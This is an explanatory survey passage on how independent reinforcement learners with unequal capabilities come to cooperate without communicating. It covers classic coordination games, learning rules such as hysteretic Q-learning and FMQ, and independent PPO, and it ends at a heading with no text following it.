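# How independent learners with different capabilities come to cooperate without communicating

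## The problem and the terms it needs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error in the same environment. One branch deals with teams whose members must coordinate their actions without sending messages, following a joint plan from a programmer or seeing one another's circumstances. The members often also differ in strength, sensors or computing power.

Two robots push a block across a floor toward a goal. One is about three times as strong as the other, and neither has a sensor that can detect the other. After every push, each robot receives a number that is highest when the block is on a marked path and falls as the block drifts away from it. If the strong robot pushes straight ahead, the block veers off for no reason the robot can observe. It has to find an angle that keeps the block on the path when combined with the weak robot's push, which it can't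 detect, while the weak robot is also searching for an angle.

Sekaran and Sen (1994) simulated a similar pair of pushers in *Learning with friends and foes*. Each agent chose a force and an angle to push a block on a field 100 units square. The two forces added as vectors, and the block moved one unit per unit of resulting force. Each agent received 50 × 1.15^(−d) points when the block was at horizontal distance d from the path, which gives 50 points on the path, about 25 at five units and about 12 at ten. Agents with a common path learned pushes that complemented each other. In another version, one agent had a maximum force of 10 units and the other had a maximum of 1 to 5, but they were pushing toward different goals. The robots described above combine the common path of the first version with the unequal strength of the second.

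### What is hidden, and how agents differ

Papers on cooperation without communication differ in what the agents don't know about each other. A robot may not know its partner's state (where it stands, what its sensors read), its partner's actions, its partner's rewards, or even that it has a partner. It may also know some of these things and not others. A camera pointed at the partner's arm would reveal its actions but not its sensor readings. The two pushers on a common path receive identical rewards, but neither can find that out. If a robot does not know it has a partner, the partner's push looks like a property of the world, such as a slope in the floor.

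Sekaran and Sen's agents did not know each other's capabilities and may not have known that another agent existed. They also had no model of the physics. An agent with such a model could work out its partner's force by subtracting the effect of its own force from the block's motion, so whether an action is hidden depends on what else the agent knows.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a distinction between learners based on whether they see other agents' actions. An independent learner learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and does not see the others' actions or rewards. A joint-action learner sees the others' actions and learns the value of combinations of actions. With two robots that have two actions each, an independent learner keeps two values, while a joint-action learner keeps four and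 a running estimate of how often its partner picks each action. Independent learning suits an agent that cannot identify the others' actions or does not know the others exist, but an agent with fuller information may also choose to ignore it and learn independently.

Agents can differ in their capabilities or in their learning rules. A capability difference is a difference in available actions, sensors, strength, speed or computing power. Sekaran and Sen's mismatched pushers differed in both strength and available actions, since the strong agent had eleven force levels and the weak one had only zero and its maximum. A learning rule is the procedure by which an agent uses past experience to choose its next action, and a rule difference is a difference in that procedure or its settings. Two robots with identical hardware have a rule difference if one revises its estimates faster than the other.

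### Games of one step and of many

Suppose the block reaches a pillar and the robots must move it around one side. Going left is shorter. If they pull in opposite directions, the block doesn't move.

| Reward to each robot | Weak robot pulls left | Weak robot pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong robot pulls left | 10 | 0 |
| Strong robot pulls right | 0 | 6 |

This is a common-payoff game, in which all agents receive the same reward. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both robots pulling left is a Nash equilibrium. Both pulling right is also one, because the reward drops from 6 to 0 if one robot switches sides alone. Only pulling left is an optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other combination of policies gives a higher reward. Identical interests therefore do not guarantee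 that agents reach the best outcome.

If both sides gave a reward of 10, the problem would instead be choosing between two optimal equilibria. As Claus and Boutilier point out, neither agent would have a reason to prefer one of its actions. If two robots each tossed a coin to decide, they would pull against each other half the time.

A Markov game runs over many steps, and the agents' joint actions change a state that affects later rewards. In the pushing task, the state is the block's position, and a shove that earns a high reward now may leave the block where the weak robot can do little to steer it. Agents in a Markov game may have different rewards, as did Sekaran and Sen's pushers with different goals.

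When the agents have one reward but cannot see the whole state, the model is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: a common-payoff Markov game in which each agent sees only its own partial observation of the state. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the following parts:

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states S
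- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ
- a function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′
- one reward function R(s, a) for the whole team
- a function O, the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount on later rewards

The pushing task becomes a Dec-POMDP if the strong robot has a camera that measures the block's distance from the path and the weak one has a contact sensor that detects only whether the block has slipped. Each robot acts on its own history of actions and observations, because one contact reading gives little information about where the block is. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy is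 far harder than planning for a single agent.

This definition can represent most differences in capability. Each agent has its own Aᵢ and Oᵢ, so agents can differ in their actions and sensors, and T can represent differences in strength. The definition leaves out computing power and the learning rule because it describes only the task. Anything the learners have in common, apart from the reward, must therefore come from outside the definition.

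### How an agent updates its estimates

Many of the earliest studies gave each agent its own copy of Q-learning, a method for single agents. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After the action it sees a reward r and a new state s′, and revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence. The discount γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to the immediate one.

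Sekaran and Sen used a learning rate of 0.2, a discount of 0.1 and a starting value of 100 for every estimate. Suppose a robot's first push leaves the block exactly on the path and earns 50 points, and all estimates for the new position are still 100. The new evidence is 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 60, which is 40 below the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate falls by a fifth of that gap, from 100 to 92.

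The starting value was set high so that even a perfect push would lower its own estimate. A learner has to explore, that is, try actions that do not currently look best. When Sekaran and Sen started the estimates at zero, the agents repeated their first path for the whole run, because every push earned something and every untried push stayed at zero. A push can be worth at most 50 / (1 − 0.1), or about 55.6, in the long run. So when estimates start at 100, the estimate for any action the agent tries falls below those for untried actions, and the agent moves on to those.

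More commonly, the agent picks a random action some fraction of the time, or uses Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value. The temperature T starts high and falls. If two actions have estimates of 5 and 3, the agent chooses the first 53% of the time when T is 16 and 73% of the time when T is 2.

Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, represent the probabilities of actions directly through adjustable parameters instead of choosing actions by comparing estimated values. They shift those parameters in the direction that raises expected reward.

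### Why a learning partner breaks the proofs

For a single agent that sees the full state, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate slowly enough. The proof also requires a stationary environment, meaning that the same action in the same state always produces rewards and new states with the same probabilities. The agent averages out randomness in these outcomes as it lowers its learning rate, and the average is only informative if the probabilities stay the same.

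Suppose the robot in the worked update is the weak one, and its strong partner shoves the block ten units off the path. The weak robot's own push is unchanged, but it earns about 12 points instead of 50, and its estimate falls to 84.5 instead of 92. If the partner did this with some fixed probability, the weak robot could treat it as noise. As Amato explains, an independent Q-learner's estimates are averages over whatever the other agents did while it was collecting data. If those agents have fixed policies, the task reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem, but partners that learn do not have fixed policies.

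At the pillar, the effect can reverse a robot's preference. Let p be the probability that the weak robot pulls left. Pulling left is then worth 10p to the strong robot and pulling right is worth 6(1 − p), so left is better only while p is above 3/8. If the weak robot tries both sides equally often, the values are 5 and 3. If it then drifts toward the right until p is 0.2, the values become 2 and 4.8, and a strong robot relying on its older experience would choose the wrong side. This is non-stationarity, the change in an agent's apparent environment caused by the others' learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general case, in which an agent's expected return may change because others update, even if its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. A joint-action learner avoids only part of this problem. Its values for the four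 combinations remain correct, but its estimate of the partner's habits still goes out of date.

Claus and Boutilier observe that independent learning can still succeed if each agent's strategy eventually settles. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) write in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but may perform satisfactorily in practice. According to the September 2026 version of Amato's text, it is still an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and what it would converge to.

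### Prior agreement

A prior agreement is anything the agents share before play starts. The common reward is one such agreement, and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Two robots from different makers would not receive the same number after each push unless somebody arranged to measure the block's distance from the path and send both robots the result. A more familiar example is a convention such as "go left round obstacles", which would settle the tie at the pillar before either robot had learned anything.

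Other agreements concern the learning itself. The decentralized methods that Amato surveys all assume that the agents use the same learning rule and update at the same time on data from the same interactions. If these assumptions fail, methods that have convergence guarantees lose them, though they may still work well in some tasks. With policy gradients, for example, if all agents apply the same update to the same episodes at the same time, their separate steps add up to the step that a single learner controlling the whole team would take. The team then converges to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small adjustment improves. This argument no longer applies if the agents' learning rules differ.

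Many learners store past episodes and relearn from them, but performance becomes unstable when each agent draws different episodes. Amato describes one remedy in which each agent files its own experience by episode and time step, keeps a store of the same size and starts its random number generator from the same seed. The agents then draw the same random numbers, so they all relearn from the same moments without exchanging anything.

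Agents with shared parameters go further and use a single neural network, which learns from every agent's data. Amato does not count this as strictly decentralized, because agents learning separately could not do it. It is a form of centralized training, which uses all agents' information and then leaves each agent to act on its own observations. He considers agreement on random seeds a gray area.

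A method's label is thus a poor guide to what its agents share. *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also studies box-pushing and addresses a difficulty in exploration. Agents that push from opposite sides cancel each other's forces, so the box hardly moves and training is inefficient. The subtitle calls the method a "communication-free framework", but the method addresses this difficulty by giving all agents access to a common pool of information.

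### From reasoning to learning

Researchers studied this question before they applied reinforcement learning to it. *Cooperation without Communication* (Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, 1986) asked how agents should act when they cannot exchange messages. Its agents reached cooperation by reasoning. The paper compared assumptions about how rational the agents are and how independent their choices are. It argued for judging whole decision procedures as rational or irrational, rather than single actions, as the usual definition does. Such agents begin with a shared assumption about how the other thinks.

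In the 1990s researchers replaced this reasoning with learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent Versus Cooperative Agents*, used agents that learn without communicating as a benchmark and asked whether agents that share sensations, episodes or learned policies would outperform them, and with what drawbacks. Sekaran and Sen dropped the sharing and considered it an advantage that their agents did not have to rely on assumptions about other agents. But both of their agents ran the same learning algorithm, so some of what Genesereth and his colleagues had asked their agents to assume was now true because of how the agents were built.

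The evidence gathered since then comes from simulations, proofs, laboratory experiments and observation of working networks. In a simulation, researchers control everything each agent sees and can show how often a particular learning rule reached cooperation in a particular game, but a different table of rewards may reverse the result. A proof covers only the games that meet its assumptions, though it covers all of them, and a proof of convergence does not necessarily establish how long convergence takes. Laboratory experiments with people or language models test learners whose learning rule the experimenter did not write. Those learners bring habits and conventions from elsewhere, which makes prior agreement hard to rule out. Observation of working networks shows what happens at scale, among equipment from many makers, but nobody can run the same network again with one agreement removed.

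## Simulations of small games: how coordination fails and which learning rules prevent it

The first simulations of independent learners gave them physical tasks, such as hunting or pushing a block, and measured mainly whether they improved. Later simulations reduced the task to a small table of rewards, so experimenters knew the best outcome in advance and could count how often the agents found it.

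### Hunters and block pushers

Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter ran its own Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration. It sensed only the relative position of the nearest prey within its range of sight, and received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move.

When one hunter could catch a prey alone, two hunters that shared a single policy, averaged their policies at intervals or replayed each other's successful chases learned faster than independent hunters but performed no better in the end. Telling each other what they saw helped hunters with long sight but slowed training for those with the shortest range, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay near a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. Hunters need to be alike to share a policy, but those with different ranges of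 sight can still learn from each other's chases if they can interpret the records.

Independent hunters did much worse when a capture required both of them. With two prey on the grid, each hunter learned to head straight for one. They succeeded when they happened to pick the same one, and their performance kept fluctuating. An independent hunter could not tell whether its partner was nearby or far away. Tan then let each hunter see its partner's relative position but still allowed no messages. These hunters learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also reported their sightings did even better.

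Sekaran and Sen's block-pushing agents learned to reach the goal together without sensing each other. In 100 runs with a common path, few pairs reached the goal in the early trials. Exploration seemed to be over after about 150 trials, and by about 400 every pair was reaching the goal consistently. The pairs needed fewer trials than a single learner with a passive partner, because the block went off the sides of the field less often and the agents had fewer positions to learn about. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sen and Weiss count this line of work among the earliest research on learning in groups of agents.

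In block pushing, a slightly wrong push loses only a few points, and the partner can correct for it. Joint capture gives no reward until both hunters are in place, so a hunter that does its half correctly may have no evidence that it did.

Sekaran and Sen saw signs of difficulty when their mismatched pushers had different goals. The strong agent needed 115 trials on average to reach its goal against an opponent with a maximum force of 3, and 268 trials against one with a maximum of 5. Giving the weak agent ten force levels instead of two made the strong agent's task harder still. The same push by the strong agent could then earn many different rewards, depending on what the weak agent did. Since the agents always chose the action with the highest estimate, an agent might never retry a good push if its first trial coincided with a bad push from the other agent.

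### What an agent gains by seeing its partner's actions

Claus and Boutilier pointed out that these early experiments had not examined whether the agents settled on an optimal outcome, or even on an equilibrium. In their own first game, each agent had two actions, and the reward was 10 if the actions matched and 0 otherwise. Independent learners coordinated within a few dozen rounds and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of 100 trials. Joint-action learners, which observed their partner's actions, were only slightly faster.

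This happens because a joint-action learner has to reduce its values for combinations of actions to one number per action before it acts. It weights the value of each combination by how often the partner has chosen the corresponding action. If the partner has gone left 60% of the time, going left is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. An independent learner that averages its own rewards for going left also gets about 6.

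Tan's hunters gained more from seeing each other because each knew its partner's position before moving, so it could approach differently depending on whether its partner was close or far off. A record of past actions only improves a forecast of what the partner will do on average, and an independent learner's rewards already contain most of that information.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier then made the game harder. In the climbing game, each agent has three actions, and both receive the reward in the cell for the pair of actions they choose.

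| | Column agent: a | Column agent: b | Column agent: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimal equilibrium is (a, a), which pays 11. Suppose that the column agent is still exploring and picks each action a third of the time. The row agent's average rewards are then:

- for a, (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- for b, (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
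- for c, (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

The row agent's average payoff is lowest for a, the action it must take to reach the best joint outcome. The column agent has the same problem, with averages of −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. Seeing the partner's actions doesn't help here either, since a joint-action learner that expects a random partner computes the same averages. If the column agent divides its remaining choices equally between b and c, it has to choose a more than 61% of the time before a becomes the row agent's best action. It has no reason to do so until the row agent does the same.

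In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the agents began by playing (c, c), which gave a reward of 5. While the column agent kept playing c, the row agent discovered that b gave 6. The column agent then discovered that b against b gave 7, and they stayed at (b, b). Neither agent could move to the row or column containing 11 without accepting −30 until the other followed.

A theorem for repeated one-step games of this kind covers both independent and joint-action learners. The conditions for a single Q-learner still apply, including that the learning rates have an infinite sum over time while their squares have a finite sum. Every action must also keep some chance of selection, and the probability of exploring must fall to zero. The probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium then approaches 1, though the argument for this is informal. The equilibrium may be the one with a payoff of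 7, and reaching it may take a long time, because each step from (c, c) to (b, b) depends on increasingly rare exploration.

Claus and Boutilier found a partial remedy for joint-action learners. An agent that knows all the joint values can work out the best reward each of its actions could bring if the partner cooperated, and choose actions using a mixture of that reward and the usual average. In another game with two optimal equilibria, agents using an equal mixture found one of them every time. Agents that used only the best possible reward did badly because they had no way to settle on the same equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for independent learners.

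### Five causes of failure

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) distinguishes five problems that can stop independent learners from coordinating and tests which learning rules overcome them.

One is the choice among equally good equilibria. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game isolates it, with a penalty k of zero or less for a mismatch:

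| | Column agent: a | Column agent: b | Column agent: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row agent: b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row agent: c | k | 0 | 10 |

Actions a and c each belong to an optimal equilibrium, so two agents that have both learned this still face the same kind of tie as the robots at the pillar.

The climbing game becomes non-stationary for the column agent as soon as the row agent switches from c to b. The column agent's action b then yields 7 instead of 0, although the payoff table has not changed.

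Noisy rewards make such changes hard to interpret. In a partly random version of the climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7. If the row agent plays b and receives 0, its partner must also have played b, because the row agent can't get 0 from b in any other way. But the agent doesn't know the payoff table, so it can't tell whether it was unlucky, its partner changed its policy, or its partner explored for one round.

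A partner's exploration is a problem in its own right, which Matignon and colleagues call alter-exploration. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If two agents each explore 5% of the time, the chance that at least one explores in a given round is just under 10%. For ten agents it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each agent rarely explores, but one or more of them are often acting at random, and the others may adapt to those random actions. To bring the figure for ten agents down to 10%, each would have to explore only about 1% of the time. An agent can't choose that rate for itself unless it knows the size of the team, and that knowledge is already a sort of prior agreement.

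The last problem is the shadowed equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium shadowed when one agent's departure from it can bring a lower reward than any single agent's departure from some other joint policy. In the climbing game, one agent departing from (a, a) can bring a reward of −30, whereas a departure from (c, c) never brings less than 0. So (c, c) shadows (a, a), and also (b, b), even though (c, c) is not itself an equilibrium. Such penalties make a partner's exploration much more damaging. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that a is worth 11, and its partner explores b once. The agent's estimate drops to 6.9 if its learning rate is 0.1, but to −25.9 if the rate is 0.9, and in that case it will abandon a.

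### Learning rules that discount bad news

Most of the remedies treat a low reward as weaker evidence than a high one, because a low reward may be due to the partner's action. They differ in how much they discount low rewards.

Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, proposed in 2000, goes furthest. Its agents are optimists. Each one assumes that the others will learn to do their part, and it revises an estimate only upward:

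Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) }

Estimates start at the lowest possible reward. Once every combination of actions in the climbing game has occurred, the row agent's estimates for a, b and c are 11, 7 and 5, and the column agent's are 11, 7 and 6. Both agents choose a, and a later reward of −30 can't change their choice.

In the penalty game, optimistic agents estimate both a and c at 10. To break such ties, Lauer and Riedmiller added the rule that an agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest estimate. Suppose the first reward of 10 comes from (a, a). Both agents receive it in the same round and adopt a. When they later try (c, c), the estimate for c only equals that for a, so neither agent switches. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that agents combining optimistic estimates with this rule find an optimal joint policy in any common-payoff Markov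 game without randomness, provided they keep exploring.

The guarantee holds only if the agents receive the same reward at the same moment, follow the same prearranged convention for ties, and are each right to assume that their partner is learning toward the common optimum. If the column agent instead always plays c, except for an occasional experiment, an optimistic row agent that has once received 11 will keep playing a and earning 0, when b would earn 6.

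Hysteretic Q-learning is a more moderate version. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, designed it for teams of robots. The agent has two learning rates, α for good news and a smaller one, β, for bad news. Writing the new evidence as δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the update is:

- if δ ≥ Q(s, a): Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α δ
- if δ < Q(s, a): Q(s, a) ← (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β δ

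With β equal to α this is plain Q-learning, and with β at zero the agent never lowers an estimate. Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 in the climbing game, so a single −30 payoff caused by the partner's stray action lowers an estimate of 11 to 10.6, instead of to 6.9 as in plain Q-learning. When the partner explores randomly, each estimate settles where the upward and downward revisions balance. For the row agent, that is about 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, so it rates a highest, the action a plain Q-learner rates lowest.

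Lenient learners, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke proposed in 2006, start out optimistic and become realistic. Each action has its own temperature, which falls every time the agent chooses it. While the temperature is high, the agent tends to ignore low rewards from that action because its partner is probably still exploring. Later it takes them into account. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their tests because its leniency and exploration schedules were too hard to tune together.

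Kapetanakis and Kudenko's frequency maximum Q-value rule, or FMQ, looks at how often an action has brought its best reward. Matignon and colleagues developed a sturdier variant, recursive FMQ, which ranks actions by

E(a) = (1 − F) Q(a) + F Qmax(a)

where Q(a) is the ordinary average, Qmax(a) is the highest reward the action has ever brought and F is a running estimate of how often it brings that reward. If the two agents manage to coordinate on a in the climbing game, 11 arrives almost every time. F stays close to 1, and the occasional −30 has little effect. An agent whose best reward was a fluke goes back to relying on the average. The rule also uses the optimists' convention for ties, and it works only in games with a single state.

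Bowling and Veloso designed "win or learn fast" (WoLF) for competitive games. The agent keeps an ordinary Q-value and a separate probability for each action. After each round it shifts a little probability toward the action with the highest Q-value. The shift is small when its current policy is doing better than its average past policy, and larger when it is doing worse. This protects a successful policy from a partner's occasional mistakes. But the agent still decides which action to make more likely using the same averaged Q-values that mislead a plain Q-learner.

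### Success rates

Matignon and colleagues ran each rule 500 times on each game and checked at the end of each run whether the agents' preferred actions formed the optimal combination. The percentages of successful runs are below, with a dash where they did not test a rule on a game.

| Learning rule | Penalty game, k = 0 | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, one random reward | Climbing game, all rewards random |
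|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100 | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| WoLF | 100 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

In the climbing game, plain Q-learners found the optimum in 16% of runs, whereas the three rules that discount disappointing rewards always found it. Each rule was tuned separately by intuition and trial and error, so these results compare each rule's best performance. The plain Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, the optimists had 3,000 rounds, and recursive FMQ had 5,000. WoLF's steps were so small that in 3,000 rounds an agent could shift at most 0.3 of its probability from one action to another, so its partner faced something close to a random player throughout. WoLF might have done better with larger steps.

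The optimists' success rate fell from 100% to 7% when a single cell became random because of how they update. The combination (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, averaging 7, but an optimist remembers only the 14 and prefers it to the certain 11. The other rules overestimate (b, b) less. A hysteretic learner with the rates above settles at an estimate of about 12.7. Recursive FMQ sees the 14 half the time, so its estimate is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, just below 11. The lower a rule's estimate, the higher its success rate. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of runs despite an estimate above 11, probably because a still looks slightly better than b while both agents are exploring at random, so most pairs settle on (a, a) before they have much experience of (b, b).

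When every reward was random, even recursive FMQ found the optimum in only 58% of runs, which Matignon and colleagues count as a failure. An agent can't tell from its own rewards whether a low one was caused by its partner or by chance, so if it discounts low rewards because its partner may have caused them, it will also discount those caused by chance.

### The exploration schedule

Plain Q-learning's 97% in the penalty game contradicts Claus and Boutilier, who had written that a penalty of −100 virtually assures convergence to the poor equilibrium, which has a payoff of 2. Both groups used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature but lowered it at different speeds. Matignon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each of several schedules, all with k = −100. In the schedules below, the temperature starts at 5,000 and shrinks by a constant factor every round. The middle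 column is calculated from that factor.

| Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature reaches 1 | Optimal equilibrium found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 80 | 0% |
| 0.99 | about 850 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | about 1,700 | 84% |
| 0.997 | about 2,830 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | more than 4,200 | 73.4% |

With the fastest schedule, the agents stop exploring before they have much chance to match on a or c several times in a row. With the slowest, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, which is higher than the best reward in the game, so the agents have not finished settling on their actions. Lowering the starting temperature from 5,000 to 500 or 100 made hardly any difference at a factor of 0.995. Success ranged from 0% to 96.6% even though only the schedule varied, so a finding that independent Q-learners can or cannot solve this game mostly reflects the schedule used.

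The best schedule reached a temperature of 1 shortly before the end of the trial. The experimenters could choose it because, unlike the agents, they knew how long a trial lasted and could check the result against the right answer. Both agents also started counting at round one, so their temperatures were high and low at the same times. In effect they shared a clock, which two robots switched on a week apart would not. Optimistic learning, recursive FMQ and WoLF need less agreement about timing, since they can work with a constant rate of exploration.

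### From two agents to five

Matignon and colleagues devised another penalty game for larger teams. If at least half the agents play a and the rest play c, everyone receives 10. If fewer than half play a and the rest play c, everyone receives −100. If at least half play b and the rest play c, everyone receives 2. Otherwise, everyone receives 0. In the random version, the reward of 2 becomes 12 or 6 with equal probability. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, first without and then with random rewards.

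| Learning rule | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 10 |
| Optimistic | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Hysteretic | 99 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 14 | 91 / 56 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 91 / 92 | 97 / 94 |
| WoLF | 100 / 86 | 100 / 87 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 |

WoLF reaches 100% with two agents, compared with 0% in the earlier penalty game, because the new game is easier for a pair. A single agent playing a is already half of the team, so an agent exploring with a random partner averages 6.7 for a, 1.3 for b and −29 for c. The right action, a, therefore looks best from the beginning. With three or more agents, b looks best to an agent whose partners choose at random.

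Without random rewards, every learning rule coped with up to five agents. With them, plain Q-learning's success rate fell from 98% with three agents to 6% with four. The random rewards also made the two equilibria harder to tell apart. Replacing the reward of 2 with either 12 or 6 raised the inferior equilibrium's average reward to 9, so the agents had to distinguish 9 from 10 instead of 2 from 10. Optimistic learners failed at every team size with random rewards because they remembered the 12, which is higher than the better equilibrium's 10.

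Recursive FMQ stayed above 90% throughout, but its settings changed with the size of the team. Between two agents and five, the learning rate for its frequency estimate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the probability that at least one agent explored in a round rose from 10% to 20%. Trials also lengthened from 10,000 rounds to 80,000, although five agents have only 243 combinations of actions in this game. A team that had to find these settings itself would need many such trials and some way to tell that it had done badly.

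### Games with more than one state

The learning rules that apply to longer games ranked differently there than in small tables. Matignon and colleagues tested four of them on a short game adapted from one by Boutilier, in which two agents can take a safe route worth 7 or a better one that requires matching actions at the next step. With a penalty of −100 for a mismatch, optimistic and hysteretic learners always found the better route, while plain Q-learners found it in 6% of 200 trials and WoLF learners in 8%. When the safe route paid 14 or 0 at random, optimistic learners never found the better route and hysteretic learners found it in only 39% of trials.

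In a hunting task much like Tan's, with two predators, a single prey and a penalty for attacking without support, the hysteretic and WoLF predators did best. They made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps, compared with about 25 for the optimists and fewer for the plain Q-learners. In a second task, four predators perceived each other only by rough direction and distance, and the optimists failed to coordinate. WoLF had the best average over five runs, but its results varied widely. Three teams reached around 100 captures per trial, while two had caught nothing after 10,000 trials. Five runs are too few to estimate how often either result would occur.

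The largest test used a surface of 270 small actuators that had to move an object to a goal. Each actuator was an independent learner that knew the object's position and its own actions. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, compared with about three for the best possible policy, and they still bumped the object into the penalized edges about four times per trial. Plain Q-learning got this far with 270 agents even though it had failed with five in a noisy table. Matignon and colleagues explain that at most 16 actuators, those under or beside the object, affect it at any moment. The number of agents whose actions matter at the same time seems to be a better guide to difficulty than team size. Later researchers built the hysteretic and lenient updates into neural networks for tasks with far more states.

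### A learner whose partner uses another rule

In these comparisons, each agent had the same learning rule, settings and actions as its partners and, in the larger tasks, the same sensors. The success rates therefore describe teams built by one designer, and provide little evidence about how differences in capability affect cooperation.

Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2005) relaxed one of these conditions by pairing an FMQ learner with one or more plain Q-learners. The mixed team could reach the optimal combination in games where plain Q-learners alone did not. The FMQ learner may help by making its partner's environment nearly stationary. In the climbing game, suppose the FMQ learner is the column agent, has received 11 once and keeps returning to a. The row agent's rewards are then 11 for a, −30 for b and 0 for c, so an ordinary average favors a, and the row agent needs no special rule to find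 it.

This is encouraging for teams whose members come from different makers, because only one member has to be built for the purpose. But the others must be willing to follow. If two persistent agents in the penalty game kept their records from different periods or with different partners, each could have received its first 10 from a different equilibrium. One would then keep playing a and the other c, and each would have reason to treat the resulting −100 as the other's passing mistake.

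## Simulations with neural networks: agents that differ in body, sensors or computing power

A table of estimates needs an entry for every combination of situation and action, so it can't work for a robot that sees through a camera. A neural network replaces the table with an adjustable function, and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Networks let researchers simulate agents with different bodies and sensors in much larger tasks. A whole team can also share one network that controls every agent.

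### How independent PPO works

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method designed for single agents. In independent PPO, every member of a team runs PPO and treats the others as part of the environment. Each agent uses two networks: an actor, which turns the agent's recent observations into a probability for each action, and a critic, which uses the same observations to predict the discounted sum of future rewards.

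Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained their agents in a repeating cycle:

1. The agents act for a number of steps, and each records its own observations and actions and the team's reward.
2. For every step, the agent computes the critic's error, δ = r + γV(z′) − V(z), where z and z′ are its observations before and after the action and V is the critic's prediction.
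3. It adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights, A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The sum A, called the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the critic expected.
4. The actor makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, up to a limit.
5. The critic moves its predictions toward the rewards that followed, again up to a limit.
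6. The agents collect new records with their changed actors.

If the critic predicts 10, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the critic then predicts 12, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.88. If the next error is −1 and the rest are zero, the advantage is 2.88 − 0.94 = 1.94, so the action becomes more likely.

The limit in step 4 uses the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one. The actor adjusts its parameters to raise the average of

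min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. If an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, the actor gains nothing by raising it above 0.36. If the action turned out badly, the actor gains nothing by lowering it below 0.24. Further change has to wait for the next batch of records.

In a team, this also makes each agent's learning change the others' environment more slowly. This protection weakens as the team grows. If four partners each raise the probability of one action by 20%, the probability that all four take those actions rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1.

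### What agents share during training

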